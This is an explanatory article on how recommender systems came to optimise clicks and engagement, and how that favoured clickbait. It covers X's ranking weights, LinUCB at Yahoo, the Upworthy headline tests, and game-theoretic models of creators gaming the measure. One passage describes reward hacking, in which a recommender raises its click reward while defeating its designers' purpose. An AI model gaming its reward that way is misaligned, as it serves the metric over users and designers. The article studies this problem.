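# Clicks, dwell time and engagement as goals for recommender systems, and how they produced clickbait

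## How a recommender chooses items, and why it needs a stand-in for what users want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as articles, videos or posts, for a particular user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, using what the platform has on record about the user. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon ran the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies made recommendation central only in the 2010s. By then most people's feeds held more than they could read. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it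 began ranking posts, its users missed 70 percent of the posts in their feeds.

Every recommender has a ranking objective, the quantity its engineers designed it to maximise when it orders items. Ideally that quantity would be user welfare, meaning how much better or worse off users are, by their own considered judgement, for what the system showed them. Platforms cannot measure this directly, but they can record whether someone clicked, kept watching or typed a reply. Engineers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that they optimise in place of what they actually want. Clicks, viewing time and shares have each served as one.

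### One request, from the pool to the screen

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Li and Gao rebuilt the system from that code in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which describes what happens when a person opens the app.

No model could score every post on the platform in the time an app takes to load, so a faster filter first narrows the choices. On X, it gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the person follows and the rest from elsewhere. Google says the same stage at YouTube reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. The filter can be crude because it only has to assemble a plausible pool. Moderation happens before this stage, so posts that break the platform's rules should already be gone.

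A small model then trims the pool, and a neural network evaluates the remaining posts. The network takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past activity. For each post, it estimates the separate probabilities that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it, click through to the author's profile, watch the video, or give negative feedback. Narayanan explains that most such models estimate how people similar to this user responded to posts similar to this one. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls this reasoning actuarial, since an insurer likewise prices a new driver's policy from the claims of other drivers of the same age and district. The predictions are rough for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent.

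Next, a formula turns the list of probabilities into one number. X multiplies the probability of each action by a weight the platform chooses, then adds the results. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a 2 percent chance of a reply counted as much as a 54 percent chance of a like. Data cannot determine what the weights should be. Li and Gao separate predicting reactions from deciding how much each should count, which they treat as the platform's own judgement. X has since revised its weights, and those it published in August 2026 give a reply 5.0.

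The recommender puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed, usually after a final adjustment that keeps one author or topic from filling the screen. Showing one item to one user is called an impression. The platform logs what the user does after each impression, such as clicking, pausing, replying angrily or doing nothing, and uses the logs to train the next version of the model.

This loop costs the platform almost nothing, but the data it produces is skewed. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top of a screen, so engineers have to separate the appeal of a post from the advantage of its position. The logs also contain reactions only to posts that an earlier version of the system displayed. If a user might have loved woodworking videos but was never shown one, the logs contain no sign of that interest. Platforms therefore mix in some unfamiliar material to discover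 such interests, and TikTok does so more than most.

### From star ratings to recorded behaviour

Engagement is any recorded user behaviour that a platform takes as a sign of interest, including clicks, time spent, likes, comments and shares. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds that these behaviours occur in the ordinary course of using the service, and that people think, rightly or not, that they correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

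Recommenders use engagement as a stand-in because it can be measured for every post within seconds. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps even a better-informed public, but a computer can't use these goals directly to choose which of 1,500 posts to put third on one person's screen. Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to trace the long-term effect of such a small decision.

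The obvious alternative is to ask people, as Netflix's early system did. It ranked films by the rating, from one to five stars, that it expected a customer to give. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings from half a million customers, about 200 each, and offered a million dollars for the best improvement to its predictions. It was by far the largest public collection of its kind. By contrast, Narayanan estimates that TikTok would collect more than half a million records from someone who spent an hour a day on it for four years, watching twenty-second videos and skipping half of them, without the viewer having to fill in anything.

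Ratings had a second weakness, which collecting more of them would not have fixed. In September 2009 YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* charted the stars users had given and showed that the overwhelming majority of videos had five. People rated videos they loved, sometimes rated videos they loathed, and otherwise did not rate. The company concluded that viewers were using the stars as a "seal of approval" and publicly questioned how useful the system was. A score that is nearly always five gives a ranking model very little information for telling videos apart. By 2016 YouTube had thumbs up, thumbs down and surveys, yet its researchers trained their model on whether people finished videos, because they had orders of magnitude more of that data.

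The change replaced stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, with revealed preferences, which are what an observer infers they want from what they do. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) arranges the signals that platforms collect on a scale from stated to revealed, and on a second scale from ambiguous to clear. A survey answer is fairly clear, but a comment is ambiguous because people comment both on things they like and on things they can't stand. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives other examples of ambiguous behaviour, such as clicking on an item merely to find out what it is, or watching addictive videos out of temptation. The paper still treats behaviour as evidence of what users want, and a like is stronger evidence than a click.

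So platforms accepted less clear evidence of what users wanted in exchange for much more of it. They also had a financial reason to use the measure that was easiest to collect. A service funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, and as Moehring and colleagues note, the extra activity also yields data for targeting ads.

### A/B tests as a second optimiser

These measures steer what people see in two ways, through ranking and through a company's decisions about what to change. Engineers propose new models, different weights, bigger thumbnails and more notifications, and choose among them with A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a service and compare the outcomes. In the usual sequence, which Stray and colleagues describe from their experience inside large companies, a team tries the change on stored data, then on a small group of users, and then extends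 it gradually if the results look good. Teams often add guardrails, which limit how far a change may lower some other metric.

Companies tend to use engagement metrics at this stage too, such as clicks, time spent or the share of users who open the app on a given day. *Better Feeds* adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. The model favours items with high predicted engagement, and the company then keeps the versions of the whole service that raised engagement. This second round of selection also affects features unrelated to ranking. For example, a team that tries several layouts and keeps the one with the longest sessions can make the app hard to stop using, even if nobody intended that.

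The second round can also partly undo a reform made in the first. Narayanan recounts how Facebook, in early 2021, used surveys of users to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world", so that it could show fewer of the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable posts but also led people to open the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

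Tests are also short, because a company that makes many changes in half a year usually cannot wait that long for each result. Without a long test, it cannot tell which change drove people away. Facebook did run a long test on notifications, and sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

### Three ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people use it to make important decisions. Test scores are the standard example. When schools use them to decide which pupils advance, teachers start teaching to the test, and a high score becomes a less reliable sign that a pupil knows the subject.

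The corresponding problem in machine learning is called reward hacking, where a system trained to maximise a numerical reward learns behaviour that scores well but defeats its designers' purpose. A recommender does this when it gets clicks by promoting articles with catchy headlines and no substance, even though every component works as its engineers specified.

Such headlines are clickbait, meaning headlines or thumbnails that draw clicks by withholding or misstating what the item contains (Facebook's 2014 definition mentioned only withholding). *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases of a recommender out of line with human values. A feed can fill with clickbait for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

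Even if the stock of items and people's tastes are fixed, the system can pick the wrong items, because the ones that score highest are not the ones users would be glad to have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports evidence of this from Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer Stanford-led study in which X's ranking treated outrage as if it were interest. Wrong selection is the easiest kind of failure to fix, because the better items already exist and a better objective could bring them up.

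The stock of items changes as creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards. They urge followers to like a post or send a message because they believe it helps their reach, and shops offer entry to a prize draw in return for a review or a share. Some responses also help users, as when a video maker notices viewers leaving and cuts a tedious introduction. Others are gaming, which means that a creator raises the measure while making the item worse for the user. Publishing the formula may help people game it, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raises about Twitter's release of its code. Once creators have adapted, a recommender with a new objective can choose only from what they have made, and they need time to make anything else. Old data also mislead, because clicks may have tracked satisfaction quite well when most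 headlines were honest and less well since creators adapted.

Users can change too. Li and Gao cite Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), who found that recommendations act as anchors: people who see a system's predicted rating shift their own rating towards it. This makes it harder to check engagement against what people say, because the system being checked has partly shaped their answers. Habits may also shift. Stray and colleagues warned in 2021 that a platform which moves from clicks to time in the app might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. However, the evidence on lasting change in users is the weakest of the three. The 2022 review by Stray and colleagues of studies on whether recommenders radicalise people found that the systems generally shift the mix of content towards what gets engagement, but that the experimental designs were too weak to establish much about the effect on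 people.

An ordinary A/B test can detect that a recommender is selecting the wrong items if someone asks the users in both groups what they thought of their feeds. It can hardly detect adaptation by creators, because both groups get items from the same pool and publishers don't rewrite their headlines for a change that reaches one reader in a hundred. Detecting slow changes in users takes longer experiments, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more. Even that wouldn't show the effect of creators adapting, because the exempt users would be choosing from the same adapted articles and videos as everyone else.

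## Clickthrough rate, and why misleading headlines win under it

Clickthrough rate (CTR) is the number of clicks on an item divided by its impressions, the number of times it was shown. If a news site shows a headline 1,000 times and 14 people click on it, its CTR is 1.4 percent. A recommender that ranks by CTR estimates how likely the user is to click on each available item and puts the most likely at the top. Stray and colleagues note that early recommenders often worked this way, and YouTube ranked videos by views for years.

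### Estimating the chance of a click

Each impression is one training example, labelled 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The average of an item's labels is its CTR so far. For an item with little history, engineers use a model such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a click from facts about the user and the item. They fit the model to past impressions so that its predictions match the logged clicks as closely as possible. The model can then estimate how likely people who have clicked on phone reviews are to click on a new one.

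Clicks are rare, so measured clickthrough rates are noisy. At a true CTR of 1.4 percent, 1,000 impressions bring 14 clicks on average, but 10 or 18 would be common. A site needs tens of thousands of impressions of each headline to reliably tell a 1.4 percent CTR from a 1.6 percent one.

More impressions don't help with position bias, the advantage an item gets from sitting near the top of the screen. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, treat a click on a search result as the outcome of two steps. The user first has to look at the result, which depends on its rank, and then has to find it worth opening. The probability of a click is the product of the two:

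P(click) = P(user looks, given the rank) × P(user clicks, having looked)

A click far down the list is therefore stronger evidence than one at the top, because fewer users look that far. The correction divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that rank. If users always look at the first result but look at the tenth only one time in ten, a click on the tenth counts as much as ten clicks on the first. Results without a click add nothing to the sum, since the user may never have seen them.

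To measure how attention falls with rank, the researchers ran a small experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, before each page of results appeared, the software swapped the top result with one drawn at random from the first 21. The same kind of article therefore appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, and the ratio of its CTRs gave the relative attention each rank received. By this estimate, the least-noticed ranks got about 12 percent as much attention as the first. In simulations, a ranker that ignored position bias hardly improved with more clicks, because its error was systematic. A ranker that corrected for this bias came close to one trained directly on experts' judgements of relevance.

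The method also works even when many clicks are careless. In one simulation, about 60 percent of clicks landed on irrelevant results, and the corrected ranker still beat the uncorrected one. But once people have looked at a result, they must be more likely to click on it if it is relevant. If misleading titles reverse that, the sign in the paper's derivation reverses too, and with enough data the method produces the worst possible order. The assumption is safe for scientific articles, whose titles mostly describe their contents, but less safe for a feed of headlines written to compete for attention.

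### Exploration on the Yahoo front page

Reweighting cannot help with an item that nobody has seen. The recommender has to show a new article to measure its CTR, and each time it does, it may lose a click that a proven article would have received. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") by playing them. The simplest solution, ε-greedy, shows a random item on a small fraction ε of visits and the item with the highest CTR so far on the rest.

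A Yahoo team developed a method for choosing the news story shown, with a large picture, in the most prominent panel on the company's front page. Human editors refreshed a pool of articles hourly, and software chose which one each visitor saw. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) scored a click as 1 and no click as 0, so an article's expected payoff was exactly its clickthrough rate.

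Their algorithm, LinUCB, describes each visitor with six numbers. Five measure how closely the visitor resembles each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth is a constant. For each article it computes:

score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x stands for the visitor's six numbers and θ for six coefficients that the algorithm has fitted to the article's clicks so far, so the first term is the predicted chance of a click. The matrix A records which kinds of visitor have already seen the article. The second term measures the uncertainty of the prediction, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article and shrinks as more do. The constant α sets how much this uncertainty counts. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, notes whether the visitor clicked, and updates θ and A for that article.

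Suppose, with invented figures, that a familiar article has a predicted CTR of 3 percent and an uncertainty bonus of 0.2 points, while a new one has a predicted CTR of 2 percent and a bonus of 2 points. The new article gets the slot because its total is higher, at 4 against 3.2. If visitors ignore it, its bonus shrinks and the familiar article returns. An ε-greedy system chooses at random when it explores, so it is as likely to retry an article that thousands have ignored as to try one that nobody has seen.

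The researchers tested LinUCB on logs instead of live traffic. In May 2009, Yahoo showed a randomly chosen article on a random subset of visits. The researchers went through these visits one by one, kept only those where LinUCB chose the article the visitor had seen, and counted the clicks. Because the original choice was random, the visits they kept were a fair sample. They tuned the algorithm on 4.7 million events from one day and evaluated it on about 36 million from the following week.

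Yahoo kept its click rates secret, so the paper gives each method's CTR as a multiple of the CTR from choosing articles at random. The ε-greedy system reached 1.596 and LinUCB 1.795, a gain of 12.5 percent. A method that was given every article's overall CTR in advance, but treated all visitors alike, reached only 1.615. Most of LinUCB's gain therefore came from matching articles to readers. When the algorithms could learn from only 1 percent of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles beat ε-greedy by 20.1 percent.

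This is good evidence that the algorithm picks articles people click, but it is harder to say whether it also helped readers. The paper's introduction gives the goal as maximising user satisfaction in the long run, but all its measurements are of clicks. The replay also assumes that one visit doesn't influence the next, so it could not have detected readers growing tired of a certain sort of headline. This may have mattered little at Yahoo, because editors had approved every article in the pool, but a recommender that draws on whatever anyone posts lacks that protection.

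### A click comes before the reading

People decide whether to click after seeing a headline, and perhaps a picture and the source's name, but before seeing the item itself. Clickthrough rate (CTR) therefore measures how attractive this preview is. The item's content affects CTR only to the extent that the headline describes it accurately or the reader remembers being let down by the same source.

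The number of people an item leaves satisfied is a product of three factors:

satisfied readers = impressions × CTR × share of clickers who are glad they clicked

A CTR ranker leaves out the last factor. This example, with invented numbers, shows how much that can matter. Two articles compete for one slot, which will get 1,000 impressions.

| | CTR | Share of clickers satisfied | Clicks | Satisfied readers | Disappointed readers |
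|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A | 10% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Headline B | 6% | 80% | 60 | 48 | 12 |

A CTR ranker shows A, which gets 40 more clicks than B would have but satisfies 28 fewer readers. If a disappointed reader loses half as much as a satisfied one gains, A leaves its readers worse off overall (20 − 40 = −20), while B leaves them better off (48 − 6 = 42).

None of the methods described so far would correct this mistake. A's clicks are real, so A keeps its lead after a correction for position. A bandit algorithm settles on A sooner and shows B less often. Ten times as much data would only strengthen the evidence for ranking A first.

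In this example, A's CTR is 1.67 times B's, so ranking A first is a mistake only if B's clickers are more than 1.67 times as likely to be satisfied as A's. Honestly labelled items satisfy similar shares of the people who open them, so ranking them by clicks will usually give the same order as ranking them by satisfied readers. A misleading headline raises clicks but lowers the share of clickers who are satisfied, because the exaggeration also attracts people who wanted something else.

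An informative headline can lose clicks by telling readers all they need to know. Someone who reads that the town library will close on Sundays may move on without clicking. The log records that impression as a 0, just as it would if the reader had not cared.

### The information gap

Curiosity helps explain why a headline can draw clicks that the content doesn't deserve. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and that they then act to close it. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) summarises later research in which the effect depends on the size of the gap. People feel little curiosity when they know almost nothing about a subject or think they already have the answer. In one trivia experiment, curiosity peaked when people put their chance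 of being right at 45 to 55 percent.

More recent experiments have tested the idea on reading. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, participants took a short test on each chapter of an article and then chose whether to read or skip that chapter. Some saw their test results before choosing, and those who learned they had got a third of the answers right were more likely to read the chapter than participants who saw no results.

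These participants discovered a gap that already existed, but a headline writer can create one. By using "this" or "she" without saying what or who, the writer shows readers that they are missing a particular fact. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias recount an early success with this technique at Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 to spread stories about social issues. One video's original caption gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family. The site changed it to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the same footage drew 17 million views.

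On Loewenstein's account such a click is sincere, because the reader wants to know the answer. But the wish to close a gap in knowledge can be strong even when the answer has little value to the reader, and it disappears once the answer appears. The reader then judges the article on its merits, but the click log doesn't record that judgment. Headline A can reach its 10 percent without a false statement, just by leaving out the one detail that would have shown most readers the story wasn't for them.

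### What Upworthy's headline tests found

Upworthy also left the best public record of how wording affects clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 of Upworthy's experiments, run from January 2013 to April 2015. In 2014 the site reached about 50 million people a month.

Editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story and pick the most promising for a trial. Visitors to the site saw a sidebar of further stories, and software randomly assigned each visitor one version of the headline and picture being tested. All versions in a test appeared in the same place on the page, so position bias cannot explain the differences between them. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, the site tried an average of 4.3 headlines per story on a small share of visitors and then switched to whichever had drawn the most clicks.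 This is a manual bandit strategy with one round of exploration.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to test whether negative words attract clicks. They registered their hypotheses before receiving the main data. They kept the 12,448 experiments, out of 22,743, that compared different headlines for the same story. These covered 53,699 headlines, 205 million impressions and about 2.8 million clicks, with an average CTR of 1.39 percent. The researchers used software to count the positive and negative words in each headline, based on a standard dictionary, and a statistical model to compare headlines within the same test.

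In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised CTR by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes, so one negative word raises an average headline's CTR from 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent. Words expressing sadness raised CTR, while words expressing joy or fear lowered it. The researchers had not expected the result for fear, and they found no detectable effect for anger. Upworthy's readers clicked more on the negative versions even though the site had presented itself as a source of positive news.

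The effect is small compared with the differences between headlines in single tests. One story had a CTR of 0.92 percent when Upworthy's headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work, and 0.21 percent when it appealed to their support for the troops. Nobody at Upworthy could have noticed the effect in a single test, because with about 3,800 impressions per headline, the margin of error is several times larger than the effect of one word. But a site that keeps the winner of every test for two years will still drift towards negative wording, without any editor choosing it.

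*Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and found that longer headlines got more clicks, as did those with words such as "I", "she" or "they". Words such as "we" reduced clicks. The result for "she" and "they" fits the information-gap account, since using a pronoun without saying who it refers to withholds a name. The study did not measure curiosity, however.

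Aubin Le Quéré and Matias tested the account more directly. Curiosity headlines had lost readers in three earlier comparisons with plain summaries, gained them in two, and made no clear difference in four. The pair suspected that both the losses and the gains were real, because a headline can be too specific or too vague to arouse curiosity. They scored each headline's concreteness by averaging published ratings of its words, in which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. These scores agreed fairly well with the judgements of 176 people (a correlation of 0.61). The researchers then analysed 8,977 tests in which several headlines had run with the same picture.

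In tests where all the headlines were very vague, the model predicted a CTR of 0.91 percent for a more concrete version and 0.86 percent for a less concrete one. Where all were very concrete, it predicted 1.06 percent for the more concrete version and 1.17 percent for the vaguer one. Clicks therefore peaked at a moderate level of concreteness, as the theory predicts. But greater concreteness brought significantly more clicks in only 8.7 percent of tests, and fewer in 50.9 percent, so an Upworthy editor who wanted clicks would have gained from withholding detail much more often than from adding it. The researchers could not rule out that the site's audience had an unusual taste for such headlines.

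A flaw in the archive bears on all these results. Matias (2024) reports that Upworthy probably did not randomize visitors properly in 22 percent of the tests, those from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. The most likely cause was a service that stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the same version of a headline until the copy expired, then switched to the next. The archive's editors told the seven teams that had published causal findings, and all of them repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests. None of the findings changed materially, and Robertson and colleagues' results were nearly identical.

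The experiments in the Upworthy archive show that wording alone changes CTR. The click data can't show whether readers were glad they had clicked, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. The experiments also don't measure how often the winning headline resembled A in the worked example rather than B. To learn what readers thought of such headlines, someone had to ask them, as Facebook did in a survey.

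Upworthy's headlines also drew fewer clicks as the site aged, which hints at dissatisfaction among readers. In Robertson and colleagues' model, an increase of one standard deviation in the site's age was associated with a drop of about a quarter in the odds of a click, while the same increase in negative words raised the odds by 1.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Readers may have learned what to expect from the stories behind the headlines, but the comparison over time wasn't randomised, and the audience and subjects also changed over those two years. A test of two headlines on the same day would miss such a decline, because both are shown to equally weary readers.

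The other comes from UC Davis' *If a Social Media Post Has Any of These Ten Features*, which describes a study of tweets by four American news outlets between 2015 and 2021. Tweets with features of clickbait got more likes and retweets overall, but those that withheld information, exaggerated or offered a list got fewer. Perhaps people open such stories in private but are less willing to endorse them in public. The evidence is thin, because the study did not count clicks and the tweets differed in subject as well as style.

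### What clicks are good for

Engineers still had sound reasons to begin with clicks. Joachims and colleagues note that clicks cost little to collect, arrive quickly and come from the users themselves. An expert paid to judge search results has to guess what somebody meant by a query, and nobody can hire experts to judge results from a person's private files. At Yahoo, where the pool of articles changed every hour, survey results would often have arrived after the article was gone. The random slice of traffic alone produced 4.7 million events in a day.

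Clicks also carry information about interest, though more in some comparisons than in others. When two people see the same headline and only one clicks, the difference probably reflects how much each cares about the subject, since both saw any exaggeration in it. LinUCB exploited this comparison. When the algorithm chose whom to show one article to, the article's click rate rose from 1.31 to 3.03 times that of random choice. When one person sees two headlines and clicks on only one, the reason may be the subject or just the wording. A CTR ranker treats both comparisons alike, although headline writers can manipulate the second much more easily.

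The wording that wins clicks is sometimes better for readers too. In an experiment, *Reading dies in complexity* offered 524 people simple and complex versions of *Washington Post* headlines. The odds that participants would select a headline were 2.83 times as high for the simple version as for the complex one. A newspaper that chose between those versions by CTR would have ended up with clearer headlines.

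A recommender also needs some estimate of interest, because nobody benefits from an article they never open. Suppose the invented example also included headline C, for a specialist essay that 1 percent of people click on and 90 percent of those enjoy. Per 1,000 impressions, C would leave 9 satisfied readers, fewer than B or even A. A recommender that ranked only by the share of clickers who were satisfied would still put C first.

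## How publishers and creators adapt to the measure

In the example with headlines A and B, the recommender only had to choose between two articles that already existed. But the author of B can see that A got the slot, and can give her next story a more misleading headline. If her pay depends on how many people open her work, she may feel she has little choice. Predicting what users will see under a measure therefore requires predicting what creators will make once they know about it.

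### A game between creators

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators as players in a game who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming the measure. Quality means work that benefits users, such as checking facts, while gaming includes using sensational language. Both raise engagement. In the paper's example, Twitter counted retweets with and without comments together. An author could get more retweets with comments by being offensive, or more without comments by writing something better.

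The game has four steps:

1. All creators choose their levels of quality and gaming at the same time.
2. A user arrives. Users may differ in how much gaming they tolerate.
3. The platform sets aside any item that would give this user negative utility, which is the model's score for user welfare. From the rest, it recommends the item with the highest engagement score.
4. The user consumes the item if its utility is at least zero, the value of doing something else instead.

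A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends the item, and pays the cost of making it either way. In a simple version of the game, where all users are identical, three formulas describe everything:

engagement = quality + gaming

utility = 1 + quality − gaming

cost = quality + γ × gaming

The 1 in the second formula is the value a user gets from an item made with no effort on quality or gaming. A unit of quality costs 1, and a unit of gaming costs γ.

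Gaming pays only under a condition on costs, which the paper states in general form:

(cost of a little more gaming) ÷ (cost of a little more quality) < (engagement from a little more gaming) ÷ (engagement from a little more quality)

In the simple version, gaming and quality add equally to engagement, so the condition is simply that γ is less than 1. This is plausible for a tweet, since an author can make it more sensational by changing a few words, while checking its facts might take hours. When the condition holds, raising engagement takes less effort through gaming than through quality, as long as users tolerate the gaming.

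Suppose a creator invests nothing in quality. She can add one unit of gaming, which lowers the user's utility from 1 to 0. If she added more, the user would leave and the platform would not recommend the item. If a rival also offers one unit of gaming, she can get ahead only by improving the item. Each unit of quality lets her add another unit of gaming without losing the user, so it raises her engagement score by two units.

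### Better articles with worse tricks

Competition therefore pushes quality and gaming up together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and gaming takes some effort, an item with more gaming than another has at least as much quality. This holds in any Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no creator could do better by changing plans alone. In the model, the creators who invest most in quality also use the most tricks, because quality makes users tolerate the tricks.

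The paper's equilibrium formulas also give the average item a user sees when two creators compete. The table applies them to the simple version of the game and compares ranking by engagement with recommending an acceptable item at random and with ranking by quality alone.

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
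| By engagement, gaming at half price (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves identical users worse off than random choice whenever a basic item has positive value to them. If it has none, both methods leave them with zero. When the platform picks at random, creators gain nothing from improving or gaming their items, so they all make the most basic item and the user gets its full value of 1. Under engagement ranking with free gaming, creators work hard to improve their items but add enough gaming to cancel both the improvement and the original value of 1, leaving the user with zero.

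More surprisingly, average quality falls in the first two rows as gaming becomes more expensive. No creator will spend more than the 1 that a recommendation is worth. If gaming is free, she can spend all of that on quality. If each unit of gaming costs 0.5, an item with quality q needs 1 + q units to compete, so its total cost is q + 0.5(1 + q), which reaches 1 when q is one third. The paper suggests that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them.

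That advice conflicts with the worry that publishing the formula helps people game it. The last column shows how the two can be reconciled. Raising the effort that gaming requires from zero to a half cuts quality by about four fifths, but users end up slightly better off because some creators now use less gaming than users would tolerate. In this version of the game, a platform that made gaming easier would get better articles but less satisfied readers. The paper's transparency result is only about quality, so it is a weak reason to expect that publishing a formula helps users.

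The results change when users differ. If their tolerance for gaming varies widely, each creator aims at one kind of user, can win only that share of the audience, and so invests less. In one of the paper's examples, with N kinds of user and gaming that is free for creators, the average quality users consume is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough kinds of user, ranking for engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking for quality, which can't happen when users are identical. With two kinds of user, the researchers found that engagement ranking served users better than random choice in some cases and worse in others.

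Quality ranking is an idealized benchmark, since platforms usually can't observe how much effort went into an item. Immorlica and colleagues suggest a platform might approximate this ranking by asking some users for feedback.

### Angry tweets and their likes

Immorlica and colleagues used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users to test the claim that gaming and quality rise together. Other researchers had collected the answers for the study of divisive content described earlier. Each participant had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the top ten in a chronological feed. Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by the anger of the tweet's author, which participants rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes.

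Angrier tweets had more likes, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the two always rise together). It was stronger for political tweets than for others, and indistinguishable from zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. The researchers suggest that the correlations may be low because participants used the anger scale differently.

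Using likes to measure quality is a bigger problem. A like is a form of engagement, and in the model gaming raises engagement. If anger attracts likes directly, angry tweets will get more of them even when their writers put no effort into quality. The paper also reports positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, so people may simply like tweets that express strong feelings. The data are compatible with the theory but would look much the same if it were wrong.

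### Annoyance and deception

In the model, users know an item's utility before they consume it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is a simplification, since real users often can't judge utility in advance. The simplification matters a good deal for clickbait. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 people who clicked on headline A were disappointed, whereas users in the model would have foreseen this and not clicked. When the paper applies the model to clicks on YouTube, it has to reinterpret the zero line as the point where a user quits the platform rather than declines to click.

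The model is therefore better suited to annoyance than to deception. It describes a recipe page that people use despite the pop-up adverts, or a good video whose presenter shouts. Visitors can see the annoyance, so the recipe or video has to be good enough for them to put up with it. A misleading headline can attract clicks without good content behind it, unless readers remember the source and avoid it next time. If they don't, the model gives no reason to expect tricks and quality to rise together.

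Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, model deception more directly. They extend the bandit problem, in which each item ordinarily has a fixed clickthrough rate. Here its creator chooses the rate by writing the title or picking the photograph, as a host on Airbnb does. The item's true value is fixed, and the recommender learns about it only from users who have clicked. Creators want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks on valuable items, but may also lose something when the description and the item don't match:

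platform's benefit = click rate × value − λ × (click rate − value)²

The number λ sets how much a mismatch between click rate and value matters. At λ = 5, the platform does best when an item's click rate is 1.1 times its value, so it tolerates slight exaggeration. Suppose that the best item has a value of 0.8 and its closest rival 0.7. The best item would bring the platform the greatest benefit, 0.67, at a click rate of 0.88. But if the platform always recommends the most valuable item, that item's creator can raise the click rate to 1 without losing the recommendation, and the benefit falls to 0.60. Recommending whichever item brings the greatest benefit doesn't help either, because the rival would bring only 0.51 even with an ideal description. The creator of the best item can still raise its click rate to 1 and be recommended.

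Collecting more data would not help the platform in this example, because it already knows every item's value and click rate exactly and still loses the same amount each time it recommends something. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the platform has to give creators a reason to describe their items accurately, and they propose an algorithm, UCB-S, that does so with the threat of exclusion. UCB-S estimates each item's value and click rate, with a margin of error for both, and recommends the item with the highest plausible value. If an item's click rate is too high or too low for any plausible value, the algorithm excludes the item permanently. The margins are wide enough that it will very rarely exclude an accurately described item.

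The researchers prove that with this threat, the platform's average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero as the number of recommendations grows. Creators of the best items exaggerate least, because they have the most to lose and the platform soon has enough data to catch them. The algorithm shows weaker items too rarely to detect a mismatch reliably, so their creators exaggerate more.

In a simulation, four creators started with click rates of 1 and adjusted them over 20 periods of 50,000 recommendations each. Under a standard bandit algorithm, all four kept their rates close to 1. Under another algorithm, UCB-S, the creator of the best item moved close to the rate the platform wanted, but the other three still exaggerated. UCB-S did worse than the standard algorithm at first because it excluded so many items that it had to choose at random.

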